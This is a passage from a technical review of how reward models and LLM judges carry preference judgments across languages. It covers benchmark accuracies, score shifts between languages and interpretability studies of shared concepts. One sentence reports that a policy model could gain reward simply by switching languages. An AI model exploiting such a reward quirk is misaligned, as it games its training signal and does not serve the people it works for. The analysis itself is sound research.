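| Spanish | 79.3 / 75.0 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 80.1 / 81.0 |
| Italian | 79.0 / 73.0 | 79.0 / 75.8 | 80.0 / 79.1 |
| Korean | 71.6 / 67.3 | 72.8 / 68.5 | 73.3 / 72.7 |
| Chinese | 70.2 / 65.6 | 72.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 69.6 |

With the two 3B models (about 3 billion parameters each), the English-trained version scores higher in every language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. All of the scores are well above 50% but well below the 86.8% to 90.0% that the same reward models achieve in English.

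The Chinese averages combine two large, opposite effects. On Chinese reasoning prompts, the English-trained reward model beat the Chinese-trained one by 26.7 points with Llama and 16.9 with Qwen, but on ordinary Chinese chat it lost by 14.0 and 11.1 points. The English-trained Llama scored 54.7% on that chat, which isn't clearly better than guessing on a few hundred prompts. Most of the reasoning prompts are coding prompts, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of what Chinese readers like. Ordinary chat is closer to what people usually mean by preference, and the English labels were least useful there in Chinese. English-trained models did far better on Spanish and Italian chat, scoring 83% to 86%.

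The target-language models learned from machine-translated text, so they may have lost because of damage from translation and not because of any advantage of English labels. The Llama reward model trained on Chinese translations scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning prompts but 86.6% on the English originals. It had evidently learned to judge reasoning, but something about the Chinese text, in training or in the test, interfered. On the Chinese test as a whole, Llama reward models trained on Spanish or Italian translations averaged 68.8%, compared with 65.6% for the one trained on Chinese translations, so training in the language of the test mattered less than other differences between the translations.

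The results for the 7B model support the same conclusion. The English advantage almost disappears, ranging from −0.9 to +1.1 points, perhaps because a larger model handles noisy text better. These results don't show whether labels from Korean or Chinese readers would have beaten the English ones. The closest evidence comes from summarisation, where Wu's team found that foreign and native labels worked equally well.

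The English-trained rankings were still useful. Hong and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the chat model to favour the best. With the English reward model, the chat model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English and Chinese reward models tied in Chinese, and in the other languages the English one did at least as well as the reward model for that language.

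Reward models already trained by other developers are also less accurate outside English. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 90.4% in English, about 80% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. OffsetBias, which is the same size, scored 89.4% in English and 73.1% in Chinese. Since guessing yields 50%, a fall from 90% to 70% halves the margin over guessing. GPT-4o, a large language model prompted to choose between two answers, also fell from 86.7% to 72.1%.

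### Twenty-odd languages

M-RewardBench provides the broadest evidence on premise 1. How it was translated matters, because a bad translation can lower a good reward model's score. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) say in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that professionals translated it in full into every language, but the benchmark's own paper reports that Google Translate produced the translations and people only checked them. Gureja and colleagues also list the lack of a comparison with human-written translations as a limitation. When they replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points.

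GPT-4o's scores suggest that some of the Chinese deficit in Hong's tests comes from the test itself. On Hong's translations, GPT-4o scored 80.4% in Spanish and 72.1% in Chinese, a gap of about eight points. On M-RewardBench, it scored 81.9% and 79.8%, a gap of about two points. The two teams may have used different prompts or versions of GPT-4o, and Gureja and colleagues removed prompts that translate badly, but the difference between the two gaps is hard to attribute to GPT-4o's ability in Chinese.

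Gureja and colleagues report results for 23 models, including four conventional reward models, which have a single output for the score. The preference labels used to train such models are mostly English, although the researchers don't document each model's training data. The best of the four, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 76.2% accuracy, ranging from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. The weakest, Tülu 2.5 13B, ranged from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese. All four stayed above 50% in every language. Their average accuracy was about 76% in Spanish and Portuguese, 71% in Chinese, and between 62% and 64% in Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian.

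Greek, Hindi and Persian belong to the same language family as English, so ancestry doesn't explain why reward models did badly in them. Script and the amount of available text are likelier causes. Gureja and colleagues found higher accuracy in languages with more data and in those written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, though the two tend to go together. Wu's team didn't find a predictor, but that doesn't really conflict with this result, since their study included only one language in a non-Latin script and none with little available text.

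Prompted language models scored about 3 points lower on average in the other languages than in English, while conventional reward models scored more than 8 points lower. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Prompted models read both answers together and write a verdict, so their stability shows that large models can compare answers in many languages, but not that a score learned from English labels transfers equally well.

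The ten best models lost about 6 points in ordinary chat and about 2 in reasoning. URM lost 20.8 points in chat, much like the English-trained reward models in Hong's Chinese test. On both benchmarks, transfer was easiest for tasks whose answers can be checked as right or wrong.

Gureja and colleagues also came close to testing order invariance by comparing each model's choice on an English pair with its choice on the translation. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No model reached 1, and in Indonesian many items had weak or negative agreement. Most of the reversals were in chat. More accurate models weren't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changed its choices between languages more often.

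The labels may also change with the language. Before data cleanup, native speakers agreed with the original English preference on 84.1% of Hindi, 86.7% of Indonesian and 80.0% of Spanish samples. Afterwards the figures were 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%. Many disagreements were on safety prompts, where a speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the safety prompts are meant to test. That is reasonable for a safety benchmark, but it means that part of the high final agreement reflects a policy about refusals rather than speakers' spontaneous preferences.

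### Newer reward models and neglected languages

Reward models have improved since 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperforms the baselines from M-RewardBench across its non-English languages. Zhou and colleagues tested four conventional reward models, two of them from the earlier Skywork series, and report that accuracy in ordinary chat and safety was often above 90% or 95%. On safety prompts, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Their main finding is that scores shift between languages even where the model ranks responses correctly. The stable accuracy they report doesn't hold for every model, since URM, also among their four, lost 20.8 points in chat in the tests by Gureja and colleagues.

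The narrowest gap is reported in *mR3* (2025), for a different kind of reward model that reasons in writing before it judges. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, which the paper compares with its own models, scores 89.6% on the English RewardBench and 89.0% on the translated M-RewardBench. This near-parity is weak evidence for reward transfer, because the models in this comparison received their instructions and reasoned in English, so they could in effect translate a Korean answer before judging it. *mR3* also trains its own models on labels in many languages and attributes their gains to those labels. Nemotron-Multilingual may have been trained on such labels too, judging by its name. It scored only 68.4% on IndoPref, a test of Indonesian preferences. IndoPref may simply be harder, but parity on a translated English benchmark doesn't guarantee high accuracy on other tests of preference.

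M-RewardBench also leaves out the languages where transfer is most likely to fail. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, uses the same languages but adds Bengali and Kazakh because it classes none of the original ones as low-resource. *Relic* reports unreliable scores for Indic languages with little text, which suggests that the omission makes transfer look more successful overall than it is.

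Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that a reward model's ranking of responses carries over well above chance between widely written languages. With labels from each language's own readers, the loss in summarisation was small, and the response picked by a reward model trained in another language was on average as good as the one picked by a native model. Reward models trained mostly on English are less accurate in languages with different scripts and less text, and accuracy often falls more for ordinary chat than for code or mathematics. An explanation based on a language-independent concept of preference would have to account for this unevenness as well as the success. For instance, the concept might be present in every language but harder for the model to compute from Greek or Hindi text.

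## Whether a translated answer keeps its score

A reward model can rank every pair of answers the same way in each language and still give a translated answer a very different score. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this difference, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why pairwise accuracy misses a shift

Suppose a response's score is the sum of a term for its content and a term for its language:

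$$r = f(\text{content}) + b(\text{language}).$$

The two responses in a labelled pair are in the same language, so the difference between their scores is

$$r_1 - r_2 = (f_1 + b) - (f_2 + b) = f_1 - f_2.$$

The language's offset, $b$, cancels when two answers in the same language are compared, so its size doesn't affect pairwise accuracy. For example, suppose two English answers score 2 and 1, and their Hindi translations score 5 and 4. The order is the same in both languages. But if a developer shows users only answers that score above 3, users would see both Hindi answers and neither English one.

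Training on English pairs doesn't push the offset towards zero, because the loss depends on the same difference. If part of the last hidden state marks the language of the text, as work on language-specific directions suggests, the offset is whatever that part adds to the score through the output vector $w$.

An offset is harmless in best-of-n sampling within one language, but it matters when a developer filters answers in several languages with one threshold. It could also matter in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues point out that a language model could get a higher reward just by switching languages.

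### The same answers in 23 languages

*MM-Eval* (2024) tested absolute scores across many languages and found that evaluators were inconsistent in languages with fewer resources. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how much scores shift when a response is translated, and in which direction. They used 100 responses from each of RewardBench's four categories, in English and in M-RewardBench's translations into 22 other languages. Four reward models scored the responses, and four prompted judges (language models asked for a rating) graded them from 1 to 5.

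Average scores differed between languages by a statistically significant amount for all eight evaluators, so none of them was score-invariant. The judges' average was 3.71 for Hindi, 3.25 for English and 3.20 for Italian. The reward models gave Greek the highest average and English the lowest. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much text exists in each language from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rank correlation between this share and the average reward score was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to score higher within this benchmark, which leaves out the least-resourced languages.

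One test applied the same acceptance threshold to all languages, set at the median score for each reward model and category. On safety prompts, Skywork's Llama-based reward model accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. A response that treated this premise as true scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, although the model ranked a better response above it in both languages.

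The paper reports a gap of up to 43 percentage points in acceptance rates between languages. This figure appears to be an average over the four reward models on trick chat questions, because the gap between English and Ukrainian given above is larger, at 44 points. Even among languages where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

These gaps are large even though language explains only about 4% of the variation in scores within a category on average, and at most 16.5%. A modest shift in scores can move many responses across a threshold in the middle of the distribution. If scores in two languages follow bell curves whose averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart, 66% of responses in one language and 34% in the other pass a threshold halfway between the averages.

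Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on safety prompts and trick chat questions. The gaps in acceptance ranged from 14.0 to 32.7 points, and both judges again tended to give higher scores to languages with less text. The paper calls these judges "frontier", though both are fairly small models from 2025.

The evaluators mostly agree on which languages are at the extremes, but not on the size of each shift. The correlation between the language averages of the two Llama-based reward models was 0.59, and the correlation for some pairs of evaluators from different families was close to zero. The shifts therefore depend partly on the evaluator, not only on the language or the translations.

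### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

Models usually perform worse in languages with less text, so one might expect lower scores there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator that is less certain what good text looks like in a language applies a looser standard. They write the score of response $i$ in language $\ell$ as

$$\text{score}_{i,\ell} = f(x_i) + \beta\,\text{NLL}_{i,\ell} + b(\ell) + \varepsilon_{i,\ell}.$$

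Here $f(x_i)$ is the contribution of the content, $b(\ell)$ is an offset for the language, and $\varepsilon_{i,\ell}$ is noise. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the response is under the base language model behind the reward model. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 adds 0.69 and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6.

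They use the total rather than the average per token because the software that splits text into tokens cuts unfamiliar languages into more pieces. Averaging spreads the surprise over these extra tokens and hides the difference between languages. For a Llama-based reward model, the total averaged 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew, while the averages per token were nearly equal.

Languages with a higher total did tend to get higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 when results from all four reward models were pooled, though it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models. Measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities gave similar results. For example, when two of the judges gave five sampled verdicts on each response, languages in which the verdicts varied more received higher grades.

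To test whether uncertainty accounts for the whole shift, Zhou and colleagues compared regressions that predicted scores from NLL alone, from language alone, and from both. Adding language to NLL significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, which would not happen if languages differed only because of uncertainty. For Skywork's Llama-based model on trick chat questions, NLL alone explained 1.4% of the variance, language alone 16.5%, and both together 20.5%. But for the reward model BTRM-Qwen-2-7B on reasoning prompts, NLL explained 21.9% and language 0.7%.

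They also ran a separate regression within each language. If uncertainty raised scores, more surprising English responses should score higher than less surprising ones. On trick chat questions, higher NLL went with higher scores in all 23 languages for BTRM, but with lower scores in all 23 for URM-Llama-3.1-8B. Across ordinary chat and trick questions together, higher NLL mostly went with lower scores. A general tendency to give higher scores under uncertainty can't produce that pattern.

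Total NLL is a flawed measure of uncertainty, however, because it grows with the length of the response. Within one language, it largely separates long responses from short ones. The reported values also look wrong, because they average about 33 per token for the Llama-based model, while guessing uniformly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8. The regressions are therefore weaker evidence than the score differences, which don't depend on NLL.

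### An offset or a narrower scale

The shift may come from a narrower scale in Hindi rather than a constant offset. Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected response in each pair, because rejected responses had a wider spread of scores. A reward model that misses faults in Hindi would score bad answers higher in Hindi than in English. If it also missed strengths, it would score good answers lower in Hindi, and its scale would be narrower.

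The spread of scores is consistent with this. After subtracting each language's average, Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.92 in English, the widest, and about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Scoring the preferred responses too would test this directly. An offset would raise their scores along with those of the rejected responses, while a narrower scale would lower the preferred responses' scores.

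Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five prompted judges the correct reference answers from five datasets, covering 25 languages in all, and asked for either a correct/incorrect verdict or a grade from 1 to 5. Because the answers were correct and parallel across the languages of each dataset, a perfect judge would accept all of them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, cite this work among studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages.

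The opposite happened with the rejected responses. A narrower scale, unlike a fixed offset for each language, can lower the scores of good answers and raise those of bad ones. Aya Expanse 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B served as judges in both experiments, but the tasks and prompts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fu and Liu mainly measured whether a judge gave the same verdict in every language. They used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that can compare more than two languages at once. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

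$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values they list for individual judges and datasets average 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with English was usually higher for European languages. It was close to zero for Llama 3.3 on mathematics in Telugu. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) later found a similar range, 0.20 to 0.55, for a base judge on six parallel datasets.

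A judge can have a low kappa even if it rarely changes its verdict. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading-comprehension dataset, so two of its verdicts would agree by chance about 95% of the time, and its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 96% agreement between languages. Llama 3.3 accepted only 53.6% of the answers on translation, so its nearly identical kappa of 0.15 corresponds to about 58% agreement. The low average kappa therefore includes both judges that almost always give the same verdict across languages and judges that often change it.

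When a judge compares answers in two languages, the direction of the shift can also depend on the language of the question. Zhou, Luo and colleagues asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favor the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favored English, but M-Prometheus, a judge trained on several languages, almost always favored the other language.

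### Shared concept or language-specific features?

If the shift is mostly an offset, a developer can correct it by subtracting from each score the difference between that language's average and the overall average. Zhou and colleagues did this separately for each reward model and category. The subtraction guarantees that the differences in averages disappear completely, though they present this as a finding. The effect on acceptance rates is more informative. The table gives the gap in acceptance rate between the most and least accepted languages, averaged over the four reward models.

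| Category | Gap before correction (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Trick chat questions | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The correction removed 60.9% of the gap on average over the 16 combinations of reward model and category. One offset per language for all categories would probably have removed less, because a language's relative scores can vary by category. For example, Skywork's Gemma-based reward model gave English the highest average of any language on reasoning prompts and the lowest on safety prompts. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a related correction for rewards based on the similarity between texts. It calibrates these rewards for each pair of languages, because similarity scores vary with the languages even when the meaning is the same.

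A language-wide offset cannot correct a response that scores unusually high or low in one language. After removing the language averages, Zhou and colleagues attributed 81.2% of the remaining variance to differences between responses that all the languages share. The other 18.8% was interaction between language and response, and this share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for Skywork's Gemma-based model. With only 100 responses per language in each category, random interaction of average size would by itself leave an acceptance gap of roughly ten points, if scores are normally distributed. Most of the gap that remained after the correction may therefore come from this interaction.

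On one reading of these results, the reward model has a preference concept that its languages share, and the offset is only a calibration error, like that of a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. The large shared component and the success of a simple correction are both consistent with this. However, the shared component includes anything that distinguishes one response from another and survives translation, such as length or the topic of the prompt, so a reward model that scored responses only on whether they mentioned animals would also have a large shared component.

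On the other reading, some of the features that make up the reward are specific to a language, or count for more in one language than in another. Interaction is better evidence for this than an offset, because it means the judgment of a particular response depends on its language. An offset alone is no evidence, since the reward model could add the same constant to every response in a language and still judge content identically. An interaction share of 18.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between the scores in two languages. If the scores are normally distributed, about one in five randomly chosen pairs of responses would change order in translation. Most randomly chosen pairs would answer different prompts, so this is not an estimate of how often labelled pairs change order.

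Translation does change the order of some labelled pairs, though, and of many more in some languages than in others. In ordinary chat, Skywork's Llama-based model ordered 99% of English pairs and 97% of Italian pairs correctly, so between 2% and 4% of pairs changed order. URM fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, so at least 41% of pairs changed order. Neither an offset nor a narrower scale can reverse a pair. A miscalibrated scale is therefore a plausible explanation for the Skywork model's results in Italian, but it is not enough to explain URM's results in Hebrew.

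Even those reversals don't show that URM uses different features in Hebrew, because it may compute the same features badly from Hebrew text. The machine translation may also have changed what the responses say, a risk suggested by Gureja and colleagues' tests with a weaker translation system. Interaction therefore combines differences in how the model scores each language with differences in the content of the translated responses.

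Translating the Hebrew responses back into English and scoring them again would help explain any unusually high Hebrew scores. If a response still scored unusually high in the new English version, translation had probably changed its content. If its score dropped, the reward model had probably treated the Hebrew text differently, although the second translation might also have repaired an error made by the first. Repeating the test with several translation systems would make such repairs easier to detect.

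## What different languages share inside a language model

According to Premise 2, a reward model works in new languages because its score depends on features that the languages share. Pretraining doesn't require such features, but several lines of research suggest that languages share a great deal in the middle layers. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the shared representations are neutral between languages or closer to English, which may determine which language's preference labels transfer best.

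### Languages as shifted copies of one another

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied XLM-R, a model pretrained to fill in missing words in text from 100 languages. They ran about 262,000 tokens of web text in each of 88 languages through the model and collected the hidden states at every layer. They described each language's states by their mean and the directions in which they vary most. Describing a typical language took 335 of the 768 possible directions.

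To find out whether languages use different directions, they removed part of the hidden state and measured the damage. For text in language $A$, they replaced each hidden state $h$ with

$$\mu_A + V_A V_A^\top (h - \mu_A),$$

where $\mu_A$ is the mean for $A$ and the columns of $V_A$ are its directions. This keeps whatever lies along those directions and discards the rest. The model's predictions became only slightly worse. With the mean and directions of another language $B$, they became much worse. But with $B$'s directions and $A$'s own mean, the damage was only moderate, particularly in the middle layers. In those layers, then, two languages differ mostly in where their hidden states are centred, and much less in the directions in which the states vary.

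A direct comparison led to the same conclusion. After subtracting each language's mean, Chang and colleagues found that in layers six to eleven (of twelve), two languages differed on average by less than a language differs from a copy of itself rotated by five degrees.

The distance between the means largely determines which language the model outputs. When Chang and colleagues moved hidden states from $A$'s mean to $B$'s and projected them onto $B$'s directions, the share of predicted tokens from $B$'s vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from $A$'s fell from 75% to 21%.

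They also found directions that work the same way in every language. Some encode a token's position in the text, which is unsurprising because the network receives position in the same form whatever the language. Others separate nouns, verbs and adjectives. These are better evidence of sharing, because the network places French and Finnish nouns on the same side without being given labels for parts of speech.

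However, position and part of speech are not meaning. The similarity between subspaces doesn't establish shared meaning either, because two clouds of points can have the same shape even if "dog" in one lies where "tree" lies in the other. Earlier studies that Chang and colleagues cite provide some evidence of shared meaning by showing that adjusting for each language's average representation makes it easier to match sentences with their translations. The sample of languages may also exaggerate the similarity, since 52 of the 88 are Indo-European and only two are African.

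If a reward model's hidden states are also roughly the sum of a part shared across languages and a mean for each language, the means would produce the kind of score offset between languages that Zhou and colleagues could largely correct by subtraction.

### English words in the middle layers

To learn what the shared part contains, researchers often use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model's word-predicting output normally uses only the last hidden state. But hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output earlier. If $U$ is the matrix that holds one vector per token in the vocabulary and $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state after layer $j$, the lens computes

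$$\text{softmax}\big(U h^{(j)}\big),$$

which gives every token a probability. These are the probabilities the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama 2. English makes up 89.7% of its pretraining text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. Depending on the prompt, the model had to translate a word after seeing four examples, repeat a word, or fill a gap in a sentence, for example with the name of the round object used in soccer. For the main experiments, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could read each version's probability directly from the lens.

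In the translation and gap-filling tasks, all three sizes of Llama 2 went through the same phases. In the largest, which has 80 layers, the lens shows no clear prediction through layer 40. The entropy of its probabilities is about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for an even spread over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy is only one or two bits, and the English word is more probable than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word becomes more probable. For example, when the model is asked to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens shows "flower" before the Chinese word.

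Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much more English. Their argument is based on how much of the hidden state points towards the vectors for output tokens. On a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%, the middle-layer states score only about 20%, and the figure reaches about 30% only in the last phase. Most of a middle-layer state therefore has little to do with choosing the next word in any language. In their view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense", which differs from the model translating the problem into English, solving it there, and translating the answer back.

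The logit lens can also make a hidden state that only modestly favours English look almost entirely English. Suppose the state's dot product with the vector for "flower" is 12, its dot product with the vector for the Chinese word is 9, and no other token scores above 0. The lens then makes "flower" $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the Chinese word, even though both score far higher than any other token.

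Some of the lean toward English may also reflect which words have their own tokens. When the model had to repeat a Chinese word, that word became probable as early as its English equivalent. In German, French and Russian, the English word still became probable first. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the lean is weaker where a language has tokens of its own.

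The lens's most important limitation for studying preference concepts is that it can show only what a token can express. It can detect "flower" because the vocabulary contains that word, but no token means "correct and polite, but twice as long as it should be". A model could therefore represent that judgment clearly in its middle layers without the lens revealing it.

### Swapping the language and the concept separately

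The logit lens shows which words a hidden state resembles, but not whether the model uses that resemblance. Activation patching tests how a hidden state affects the model's output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run (the donor) into the same layer of the other (the recipient), and lets the recipient run continue. If the output changes, the copied state carried information that the later layers use.

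Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used this method on word translation in the smallest Llama 2 model (*Separating Tongue from Thought*, 2024). In one experiment, the donor prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the recipient prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the donor prompt's last token into the recipient prompt, one layer at a time.

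When the state was copied at any of the first dozen layers, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", and from about layer 17 on it gave "libro", Italian for "book". The state copied at layers 12 to 16 therefore specified the output language but not yet the concept, which shows that the two can vary separately.

However, this result doesn't rule out a separate concept of a book for each language. The model might take the German concept and apply a German-to-Italian translation step to it. To test this, Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden states of the word being translated, and averaged them over donor prompts in five different pairs of languages. If the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, then the average over $k$ languages is

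$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

The average preserves the concept. If concept and language were entangled, the average would be a mixture that matches no language, and translation should get worse.

When the donor state was averaged across several language pairs, the model gave the Chinese word for the donor concept a higher probability than when the state came from a single pair. Averaging over several prompts in the same language pair did not help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The result also held for the largest Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. In another experiment, the model wrote a dictionary definition for an averaged concept. These definitions scored about as similar to real ones as those the model wrote when given the word itself.

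In the main averaging experiment, Chinese was both the output language and one of the donor words' languages. One of the five averaged states therefore came from the Chinese word the model was supposed to produce, which may have contributed to the improvement.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the shared concepts are neutral between languages. If Llama 2 converted the German, Dutch and Russian words for a concept into the same English-like state, averaging those states would work just as well.

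### Shared concepts during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) later repeated the averaging experiment with donor languages that excluded English and both languages of the recipient prompt, so the donor and output languages did not overlap. They used 256 pairs of nouns and counted a translation as correct only if the whole word matched. Their main model was EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mostly on European languages. They tested 26 copies of it saved during pretraining to see when shared concepts appear.

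The model shared concepts between languages early in training. For most language pairs, throughout the saved copies, it translated a noun from the averaged states about as accurately as it did normally, or more accurately. Körner and colleagues found little sign that the model first learned separate English, Spanish and Polish concepts and merged them later. The saved copies come from before any instruction tuning, so sharing between languages doesn't depend on preference labels, at least for ordinary nouns.

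They also compared the multilingual average with states from a prompt that simply copied an English word. If the shared medium were English, the English states should have worked best. They did when the output was also in English, but when the output was Chinese or Russian, the multilingual average worked equally well or better. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that everything passes through English, because each multilingual state was an average over dozens of language pairs and each English one came from a single pair, so averaging could have removed noise that the English states still contained.

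Körner and colleagues had native speakers classify the errors and found that some of the gains from patching didn't reflect better translation ability. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado", while the dataset's answer was "attorney". The averaged states produced "attorney" because the other languages have separate words for the two meanings and the donors all referred to the lawyer. Patching also made the model translate French "tour" correctly as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged into English. These cases weaken the claim that averaging gives the model a cleaner concept to translate. They are still evidence of sharing, since averaging could select the right meaning only if the model represents that meaning similarly across languages.

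The model used the shared concepts better in some languages than in others. It mostly failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which were absent from its training data. Cantonese was also absent, but the model handled it fairly well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin. Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian.

In the last tenth of pretraining, the developers replaced translations that mostly involved English with translations among many languages, and accuracy rose for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new translations aligned these languages better. But the developers increased the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

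Among the model's errors, partly correct answers, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", outnumbered completely wrong ones. A reward model that worked with concepts this coarse could still judge whether an answer is on topic, but might miss a distinction that decides whether the answer is right.

### How much passes through English?

Wendler and colleagues used prompts with one obvious single-word answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four other models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word, they used the logit lens to check whether its English equivalent had appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". Overall, English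 equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but rarely for prepositions and articles in Llama and Aya.

The share also depended on the model. For Mandarin, it was 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training reduces reliance on English, and that greater size may too. Aya fits the first explanation better, since it has half as many parameters as Llama but many more training languages. For the European languages, the counts include some words spelled the same in English, such as Dutch "water", which the lens can't distinguish from English.

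Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote about by adding a vector to the hidden states. To make a model write about love, for example, one can subtract the hidden state for "hate" from the state for "love" and add the difference at a chosen layer. They computed vectors for 72 target words in each of the five languages. English vectors worked best overall, even when the prompt and output were in another language that had its own vector. They conclude that the space isn't universal, because otherwise vectors from all languages would work about equally well.

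That conclusion requires that a model represents "love" equally accurately in every language. A model that has read far more English than Dutch will probably have a less noisy state for the English word, so the English vector could work better even if the space is neutral between languages. Some of the other results are consistent with a shared space that has a separate component for language. The vectors for the same word in different languages were fairly similar. A hidden state partway between the Dutch and English versions of "the capital of Canada" led to a right answer about as often as either version alone, although the model tended to answer in English.

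These experiments also can't show whether models lean toward English itself or toward whichever language dominates their training data, because in most of the models that language is English. Qwen also learned from a large amount of Chinese text, but a model trained mainly on Japanese would be a better test. If Japanese words appeared in its middle layers when it translated from French to Korean, Llama's lean toward English would come from the mix of training data, and developers could change it.

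### When a model leaves the shared space

Larger models seem to rely less on the English-like space, which does not always help them. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models the same multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages, covering reading passages, general knowledge and common sense. Every four layers, they compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers, the smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model gave the English translations a higher probability. The largest model in each family shifted towards the question's language well before the final layer, starting at about layer 22 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

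Models were generally less accurate in languages where they favoured native wording, and their answers in those languages agreed less with their answers in other languages. The relation was weaker in larger models, which may store enough knowledge in each language to depend less on transfer. This correlation doesn't prove that separate processing does harm, because a shortage of training text in a language could cause both poor performance and poorly aligned hidden states. Lim and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states directly. Pushing them towards English improved the smaller models' performance, while pushing them the other way made answers less consistent and much less accurate.

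Their results also show that a shared concept space guarantees little. Averaged over languages, Qwen 2.5 3B answered 51.7% of the reading questions correctly. Of the questions it got right in one language, it got 59.9% right in another. If success in one language were unrelated to success in another, the second figure would also have been about 51.7%. A model may well represent "lemon" in nearly the same way across languages and still fail to answer a question about a paragraph in one language that it answers correctly in another. The reading questions are probably the closer comparison for reward models, which score whole responses.

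### An English default before content

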